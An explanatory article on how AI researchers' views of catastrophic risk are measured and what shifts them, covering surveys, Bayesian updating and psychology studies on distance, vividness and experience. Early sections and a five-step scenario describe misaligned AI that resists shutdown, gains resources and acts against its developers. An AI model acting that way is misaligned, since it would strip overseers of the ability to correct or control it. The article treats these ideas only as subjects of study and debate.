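# What changes AI builders' minds about catastrophic risk

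## What AI builders believe, and how a change of mind is measured

AI builders are the people who design, train or engineer AI systems, in companies or universities. They disagree widely about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Some have changed their minds in public. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other scientists of similar standing think the fear has almost no basis.

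Some builders worry that people will use AI to do harm, for instance to engineer a virus. Others worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Safety researchers add that such a system might resist correction. It cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason, called an instrumental incentive, to avoid shutdown and gain resources.

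Builders often express their overall view as one number, p(doom), the probability they give to AI leading to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, that the figure is effectively zero. LeCun is a sceptic, meaning someone who has considered the case for catastrophic risk and rejects it or gives it a very low probability. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives at least 10% and calls that chance "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

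### A new probability, a new concern, a new action

An AI builder who says "I changed my mind about AI risk" may mean that they now assign catastrophe a different probability, feel more or less concerned about it, or act differently. Any one of these can change without the others.

The best way to measure a change in probability is to ask the same person the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute does something close to this with a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 round in which the panel again answered a question from its first round in 2025. Most surveys of AI researchers instead draw a fresh sample each time, so their averages can shift because different people answered. Asking people what they used to think is easier but is the least reliable method. People tend to remember their old estimates as closer to their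 present ones, while someone telling a conversion story has a reason to exaggerate the change. A dated statement from before the change is better evidence than any later recollection.

Researchers measure concern with rating scales, or by asking an open question and counting what people mention. A rating mixes likelihood with severity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it seemed especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. People also agree easily with general statements about concern. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

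Actions such as resigning, changing research topic, refusing a piece of work or signing a statement have the advantage that outsiders can date and check them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But signing carries less risk when a thousand colleagues sign too, and people resign for many reasons. Inaction is just as hard to interpret. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass people in every cognitive task soon and who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Grace and her colleagues found a milder gap between belief and action in 2023. About 54% of respondents called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, yet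 respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### How far evidence should move a probability

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability theory, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If a builder thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will end in catastrophe, and then learns something three times as likely to turn up if that claim is true as if it is false, the builder's estimate should rise to about 14%.

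Picture 1,000 possible worlds that fit what the builder knew before. The danger is real in 50 of them and absent in 950. Suppose the evidence turns up in 60% of the dangerous worlds and in 20% of the safe ones, which makes 30 dangerous worlds and 190 safe ones. The builder must now be in one of those 220 worlds, and 30 of the 220 are dangerous:

P(danger given the evidence) = (0.05 × 3) / (0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.15 / 1.10 ≈ 13.6%

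Only the ratio of three matters. With 30% and 10% in place of 60% and 20%, the answer is the same.

So this builder still thinks catastrophe is unlikely after seeing evidence that clearly favours the danger. Another piece of equal strength would raise the figure to about 32% if it were independent of the first. Two colleagues who both became worried after reading the same essay count as one piece of evidence. The same arithmetic can be used to check what people say moved them. Someone who goes from 5% to 50% after one demonstration has treated it as 19 times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. That may be right, but the person ought to be able to say why. Evidence that is equally likely in both kinds of world should leave the 5% unchanged, however vivid it is.

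### What the AI Impacts surveys found

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked published AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In October 2023 it expanded the pool to six publication venues and offered $50 for taking part. It found working addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

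The main risk question starts from an assumption. Respondents suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and her colleagues report these results:

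| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

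The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Risk estimates did not rise over those fourteen months. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. AI Impacts described an argument that recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

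People can bring forward their forecast of when the machines will arrive by decades without changing their estimate of the danger, because the outcome question assumes that the machines arrive. Even an unconditional p(doom) would shift less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher gives 70% to such machines arriving this century and 5% to catastrophe if they do. If ChatGPT persuades the researcher to raise the 70% to 90%, the overall risk rises only from 3.5% to 4.5%. A fluent chatbot is strong evidence about the pace of progress, but it is much less obvious whether one is likelier to appear in a world where AI later escapes control than in one where it does not. The respondents seem to have answered accordingly.

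The comparison is limited because different people answered in the two years, and only 559 answered the outcome question in 2022, against 2,704 in 2023. The wider pool probably doesn't explain the result, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held views very similar to the whole group's. The surveys also can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because two widely publicised open letters about AI risk appeared in the same months. But the letters make the flat result more striking. If that year's product launches and public warnings had alarmed AI researchers in general, we would expect their average estimate of the worst outcome to rise, but it went down.

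From 2016 to 2022, the median probability given to an extremely good outcome halved, and the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68%. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, so a survey that recorded only p(doom) would have missed the rise in concern.

### Why the wording changes the answer

Respondents in 2023 also received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. The share was 41% for the same question limited to 100 years, and 51% for the question that gave human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause.

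Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome overall. Yet respondents gave higher probabilities when asked about loss of control, with a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different random groups answered the two questions, and the gap is small, but its direction fits a familiar finding in psychology that people find an event easier to imagine, and so judge it more likely, when they are given a cause.

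Other differences are far larger. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. When AI Impacts instead supplied the years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied 34 years. The forecast for when AI could do every task is nearly 70 years from the forecast for when it could do every occupation, although the two achievements are almost the same. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and her co-authors discuss, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had first seen the odds of rare events such as death by lightning.

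Analysts sometimes misread what a survey answer means. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. The institute then presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid.

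Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the AI Impacts survey framed its extinction question. It also placed the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on catastrophic AI risk. The figures are also open to doubt because 85% of the researchers did not respond, and because it is unclear what "5%" means from people who seldom deal in small probabilities.

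Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replied to these points in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so few people could have joined or stayed away because of the extinction questions. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. A person whose real estimate was one in a million would naturally type 0% or 1%, so confusion about tiny numbers does not easily explain a median of 5%. Her strongest reply is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a surplus of people already interested in and worried about the topic cannot account for the overall median.

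That last reply raises a problem, though, because the survey defines "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who chose that answer probably came up with a number on the spot, and it is odd to call that number a belief, let alone one that could later change. Grace grants that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. In the same 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The surveys refute the claim that nobody in the field takes the danger seriously, but they are weak measurements of settled opinion.

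### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflects the field's opinions. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the survey reached 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. About 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. This is broadly consistent with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

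The UCL survey also asked an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 1.4% of respondents had no worries, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, behind hype, bias and privacy. The alignment or control of AI systems was mentioned by 4.0%, and the disempowerment of humans by 1.0%. The percentages in the full table add up to well over 100, so one answer could fall under several headings, and these last three categories together cover at most 8.4% of respondents.

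Karanam reads the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. She is right about the headlines, but the result does not contradict AI Impacts. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake videos, which are already here. When AI Impacts asked about eleven scenarios, the same everyday harms ranked highest, with 86% saying the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. But more than 30% said the same of every scenario on the list, including those in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful. An open question measures only which concerns come to mind first, so a builder's answers to direct questions about a risk could change a lot before that risk appeared in their answer to an open one.

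AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%. It also notes that the UCL team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires and does not appear to have reported any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. AI Impacts ran the competing survey, but its 15% response rate is much higher, and a rate as low as 4% leaves a lot of room for bias in either direction.

### Familiarity and concern

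Severin Field surveyed experts to learn why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied, about 10%. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from the objections in 42 transcripts of Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with AI researchers. They also rated how well they knew certain technical terms.

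Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives towards self-preservation and control. When asked to rate the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

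The tool group knew less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the standard name for the idea behind instrumental incentives, or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which does not fit that figure.) The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such terms, and Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin with clear concepts.

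The correlation between knowing the arguments and being worried does not show that sceptical builders would become worried if they learned them. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 are already worried because of their temperament or their friends, and reading about AI safety changes nobody's mind. If 80% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others read about it, 16 of the 24 readers (67%) are worried, compared with 4 of the 76 non-readers (5%). A survey of this group would find a very strong link between knowledge and concern, although the knowledge had no effect.

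Field's sample is prone to that kind of distortion because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through one fellowship for people who had already chosen the subject. The terms in the test are partly one community's vocabulary, so knowing "coherent extrapolated volition" (a proposal to build AI around what people would want if they knew more) may mainly show whom a person talks to. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, and by the same reasoning a sceptic could claim that learning how the systems work makes people less worried. Neither inference is sound. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave probabilities that were similar to, though somewhat higher than, those of people who had thought about it less. Only an experiment that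 assigns the arguments at random can separate the effect of reading them from existing differences between people who read them and people who don't.

### Who ends up in the sample

A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who is in the sample, not from anything that happened to them. The imaginary readers above are one example, and non-response could produce others in any survey. AI Impacts looked for such effects in 2023 and found that women took part at about 66% of the general rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the general rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These biases partly offset each other, and the groups are too small or too similar to the rest to move the median far. Researchers who refuse such surveys on principle are harder to count. When AI Impacts asked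 non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only twelve answered, and two said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

Smaller studies depend even more on who takes part. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, whose views may differ from those of their less prominent colleagues. Public changes of mind are a still more selective sample, because a builder who becomes alarmed has a reason to write an essay, sign a letter or speak to a reporter, while one who is unmoved by the same argument leaves no record. A collection of these accounts can show what people say changed their minds, but on its own it can't show how often the same thing failed to change anyone's mind.

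*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a news article published in Digital Journal on 7 November, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future (5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower"). Progress in AI since then makes a large shift in opinion believable, but the 2023 question offered five speeds and no option to stop, and respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Without details of the new survey's sample and exact question, the two percentages can't show whether researchers changed their minds or a different group answered a different question.

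## How distance, concrete detail and experience affect judgements of risk

Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence much sooner but did not raise their estimates of the danger. This would surprise many professional risk communicators, who usually assume that people neglect a danger because it seems distant, abstract or unlike anything they have experienced. They therefore advise making the danger feel near, telling a concrete story about it and, where possible, letting people see it for themselves.

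Vividness alone is not evidence, so if vivid details raise a builder's estimate of a risk, either they gave the builder new information or the builder responded to the presentation. Psychologists have studied the effects of distance, detail and experience in hundreds of experiments, and several of the most famous results shrank or disappeared when larger teams repeated the experiments.

Nearly all the participants were lay people, many of them students or paid online volunteers. One experiment below used professional forecasters, and none recruited AI builders, who know more about the technology and often have firmer opinions about it.

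### Construal level theory

Psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory is the most influential account of how distance changes thought. It concerns psychological distance, which is how far an event feels from oneself, here and now. *Climate Change From a Distance* traces the idea that perceived distance shapes behaviour to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Trope and Liberman divided psychological distance into four kinds, which *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) lists as distance in time, distance in space, social distance (how remote the people involved are from oneself) and hypotheticality (how unlikely the event seems). A builder who pictures an AI catastrophe in 2070, on another continent, caused by strangers' software and with a one-in-a-thousand probability, is picturing an event that is distant in all four ways.

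According to the theory, people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about near ones. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal*, describe abstract thought as focusing on a few features that convey the essence of an event, and concrete thought as taking in its incidental details. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a defence of the theory, argues that people think this way because abstract features change less over distance. A year ahead, the guest knows that the event will be a wedding but not whether it will rain.

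According to the theory, abstract thinking affects choices because people judge distant events more by their general character and near ones more by their practical details. Risk communicators have added their own inference that people who think of a danger abstractly feel little fear and see nothing in particular to do about it.

Liberman and Trope tested whether people describe activities more abstractly when the activities are further in the future, in a 1998 study with 32 participants. They used a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, which asks people to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each everyday activity. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". Half the participants imagined doing 19 such activities tomorrow, and the other half imagined doing them next year.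 Liberman and Trope then counted how many abstract descriptions each person chose.

The group that imagined next year chose more of them. Psychologists measure such a gap with d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here d was 0.92, which is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would have a 74% chance of scoring as more abstract than a random person from the "tomorrow" group. A 50% chance would mean no difference. But with only 32 participants, the plausible range for d ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

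### How the theory fared in replication

According to Calderon and colleagues, Soderberg and her co-authors pooled the results of hundreds of further experiments in 2015 and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for journals' preference for positive results, the estimate fell to nearly zero. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, by McCarthy, Hartnett and colleagues, reports that several laboratories retested a related finding, that distance increases how much calling a stranger "warm" or "cold" affects people's impressions, and failed to reproduce it.

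The largest test is the Construal Level International Multilab Replication (CLIMR), by Calderon and colleagues. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people, whose average age was 21.6. The team published its analysis plan in advance. It randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments, each on a different kind of distance, and then to the near or far version. The experiment on time copied Liberman and Trope's, and the experiment on space copied a 2006 study by Fujita and colleagues. The team found no suitable original for the other two kinds of distance, so it adapted the same designs. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form.

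| Kind of distance | Near version | Far version | Average abstract choices, near | Average abstract choices, far | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home just outside one's city | A new home in a distant city | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend move, 95% likely | Helping a friend move, 5% likely | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 |
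| Social | A person much like oneself | A person unlike oneself | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 |

Only the result for time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was 9% of the size that Liberman and Trope had found. An effect of that size (d = 0.08) lowers the 74% chance to about 52%. An experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to detect it reliably. The median experiment in the earlier literature had 70.

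The result for social distance was the opposite of what the team predicted, and they identified the cause. People rate the form's abstract descriptions ("securing the house") as more flattering than its concrete ones ("putting a key in the lock"), and participants gave more flattering descriptions to a person like themselves. The effect disappeared when the team controlled for this.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory by arguing that CLIMR's samples included many inattentive people and many who were not native speakers of the study's language. It also argues that some translations lost the original meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or confounded with how pleasant the descriptions sounded. It reports a reanalysis and a new replication that both show an effect of distance in time.

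About 17% of participants failed a question that checked whether they had understood the instructions, but excluding them barely changed any estimate. The effects also did not differ detectably between countries or languages. The objection that the manipulations were weak is harder to dismiss. People rated "next year" as much more distant than "tomorrow", but those raters had not taken part in the experiment itself, so the team did not measure how distant the events felt to the people who had. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also questions the measurement, because the form captures only whether people think about why or how they do something, and the theory covers more. Yet the form responds strongly (d = 1.42) when experimenters directly ask people to think in abstract or concrete terms, so a large effect of distance on this kind of thinking should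 have shown up.

Both sides now have evidence that people think a little more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow, but they disagree about whether the effect is big enough to explain anything. CLIMR's estimate of the effect of distance in time rose to 0.12 when its team allowed for the flattering descriptions. A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), supports the more pessimistic view. It repeated 20 published studies, drawn at random from the theory's literature, with two and a half times the original number of participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

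CLIMR did not test whether distance changes how much people worry or what they do. Nearness might still affect both, for instance because people care more about events that will affect them personally. But a builder who says "it suddenly felt near, and then I took it seriously" can no longer rely on construal level theory to explain the connection.

### Making a risk feel near

Psychologists have tested the advice to bring a risk closer most thoroughly on climate change, a slow, global process whose worst effects fall on future generations and other countries. In one of the most influential studies, Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) surveyed 1,822 people across Britain about all four kinds of distance. They found that people who felt climate change to be closer were generally more concerned about it, which fits the advice. However, people who expected serious effects on distant developing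 countries were also more prepared to act, perhaps because they saw those effects as a matter of justice.

The British study also collected its data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the worry or the sense of nearness came first. Feeling that a problem is near may make people worry about it, but worried people also read the local flood report, notice the early spring and come to feel that the problem is near.

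Experiments can test the effect of distance by presenting climate change as a nearby problem to some people and a distant one to others. Brügger and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 and concluded that the tests had not shown the expected gains in action or policy support. They gave psychological reasons why emphasising local effects might help some people, leave others unmoved and make still others less willing to act. Someone who feels threatened, for example, may deny the threat to protect themselves. A local example may also make the problem look smaller. A resident who learns that climate change will bring wetter winters to the town may reasonably decide that this is tolerable.

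*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg, 2023) reviews opinion polls and academic studies. It concludes that most people already see climate change as happening now and close to home, although campaigners had been trying to convince them of this. It also finds no consistent evidence that people act less when the problem feels distant, or that making it feel closer leads them to act more.

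The same mistake would be easy to make with AI builders. Researchers who already expect high-level machine intelligence within decades hardly need reminding that it is coming, and the disagreement is about what happens when it arrives.

Two recent projects used AI to make a risk feel closer, and both changed people's feelings more than their opinions. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read personalised, AI-written letters about climate change that were framed as coming from the future. The letters raised empathic concern but did not change readers' sense of uncertainty or of personal connection to the problem. The paper interprets this as a limit on what personalised messages can achieve, even when they stir emotion.

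In the other project, *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system on a personalized simulation of a distant policy risk coming true. One experiment dealt with science funding and the other with satellites. Compared with a scenario written by an expert, the simulations made the risk feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a scale similar to d. The gains were 0.80 and 0.90 compared with people who had written about something unrelated. The effects on attitudes to the policies were less consistent.

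Two differences between the topics could explain this. In the preceding two years, the news had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellites. Among people who had not used the simulation, political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to science funding as in attitudes to satellites. People who have already heard the arguments and taken sides are likely to be harder to persuade. If so, catastrophic AI risk would be more like science funding for AI builders and more like satellites for most of the public. A simulation that shifts a lay audience's opinion might make attendees at a machine learning conference feel closer to the problem but leave them just as divided.

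### Concrete stories and the identifiable victim

Much advice on communication recommends vivid detail as a way to make distant problems feel closer. The best-known support for this advice is the identifiable victim effect, the finding that people give more to help one named person than to help many people described by a statistic. In a 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants five dollars for an unrelated task and then invited them to donate some of the money to a charity fighting hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Participants who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

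The result became common in advice to charities, but the effect is weak across the literature. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 estimates in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between presenting an identified victim and giving help, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in giving. The effect was stronger under some conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single child in poverty. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed those estimates in 2023 and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated parts of the 2007 study with 1,004 people, who made hypothetical donations, and found no identifiable victim effect. People may behave differently with real money, so this does not fully settle the matter, but the original result looks unusually strong for an effect that is generally weak.

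Donations also measure sympathy, which is only part of a judgement of risk. Rokia's story gives a donor no reason to think hunger is more common than the statistics indicate. Similarly, the story of one person harmed by an AI system may make a builder care more about that harm without giving them evidence of how often it occurs.

### When detail makes a story seem likelier

Concrete detail can also directly distort probability estimates. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which suit very small numbers) were 0.14% for the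 suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The second answer cannot be higher than the first if both are right, because the first covers every case in which relations break off, while the second covers only those in which Russia also invades Poland. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction error. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group that saw the more detailed version gave an answer more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which otherwise seemed to have none. The 2023 AI Impacts survey showed the same pattern when its question about extinction named loss of control as the cause.

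Stories about AI catastrophe often have many steps. Suppose one runs like this. A company trains a system whose goals differ from the intended ones. The company's tests miss the difference. The company gives the system wide access to other computers. The system acts against its developers' wishes, and people then fail to regain control. A listener might give each step an 80% chance and come away thinking that the whole story is about 80% likely, since no single link seems weak. But for all five to happen, the probabilities multiply:

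0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A story made of five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about a one-in-three chance of coming true. Adding a sixth such step to make the story more vivid lowers the chance to 26%, though the story may well sound more convincing.

This arithmetic does not always favour the sceptics. The 80% for each step has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened, and earlier steps often make later ones much more likely. A company whose tests missed a dangerous flaw, for example, probably has no reason to withhold access. If the right figure for each step is 95%, the probability of the whole chain is 77%. A sceptic can make nearly any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a cautious number without accounting for the earlier ones.

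The story is also only one route to the outcome. If ten independent routes to a catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Refuting one detailed scenario therefore removes only that scenario's share of the risk. *The As-If Machine* notes that specific details make an imagined future more concrete but also give people more to dispute. A builder who objects to one improbable step in a scenario may reject the general claim too.

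Detail can still be a good reason for a builder to change their mind if it includes a mechanism they had not thought of. To distinguish this from a conjunction error, the builder can first estimate the probability of the broad outcome, loss of human control by any means, and then of the detailed story. If they learned something real from the story, their estimate for the broad outcome should rise too. If only the story seems likely, they were probably persuaded by its details.

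### Described risks and experienced risks

People can learn about a rare accident by reading its probability or by using a system many times and seeing what happens. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed in 2004 that people choose differently in these two situations. They gave 100 people the same gambles. Half of the people read the probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before making one choice that counted.

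In one gamble, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling.

Much of the gap arose because people sampled so little. The median participant pressed the two buttons about 15 times in all. Someone who presses the risky button seven times has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time, and a person who never sees the loss has no reason to avoid that button. In 2018, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some of it remained when people had seen representative samples.

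AI engineers are often in the position of the people pressing buttons. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each time it runs a certain kind of task, and an engineer runs it 50 times. The chance of no accident is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the engineer will probably see none and come away thinking the system is safe. If the engineer initially thought the system was equally likely to have this flaw or no flaw, then by Bayes' theorem 50 clean runs should lower the probability of the flaw only from 50% to 38%. The engineer would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

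If a system has an accident in 1% of runs and 100 engineers each run it 50 times, about 60 will see no accident, 31 will see one, and 9 will see two or more. The 31 who saw one might estimate the rate at 2%, twice the true figure, while many of the 60 might put it at zero. Honest colleagues can therefore disagree about how dangerous a system is even if they are equally intelligent, share the same values and know the same literature. A frightening incident that changes an engineer's mind is real evidence, but it should be counted together with everyone else's uneventful runs. Someone who has never seen a problem should likewise ask how many runs their colleagues have done and what happened in them.

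A clean record is even weaker evidence about the largest risks. The runs in the example all involve the same system, but builders who fear loss of control mostly worry about systems more capable than the ones they have used. Good behaviour from a weaker system is evidence about a stronger one only to the extent that the two are alike. The probability of human extinction cannot be estimated from repeated trials, so any estimate has to come from description, argument or evidence about smaller failures.

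In 2006, the psychologist Elke Weber used the gap between description and experience to explain why global warming did not frighten most people. She argued that personal experience causes fear more readily than statistics do. Few people had yet lived through an event that they attributed to the warming climate, so they might accept the scientific reports without feeling alarmed. Yoshua Bengio's account of understanding the dangers of AI before he felt them closely fits this pattern. Weber's argument also implies that people who rely on experience will neglect a rare danger most of the time and overreact just after it strikes, because they give recent events a lot of weight.

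Weber was still wary of trying to frighten people with vivid images. She cited evidence that people have a limited capacity for worry, so alarm about one danger may reduce concern about another. She also noted that people often take one protective step and then feel they have dealt with the problem.

### Framing experiments on AI risk

Weber's point about limited worry resembles the critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten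 all the news texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are small, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, a similar shift on a ten-point scale was not significant after correction for the number of tests. People who had read about extinction were not consistently less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms somewhat lower, but the difference was just short of significance after correction, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

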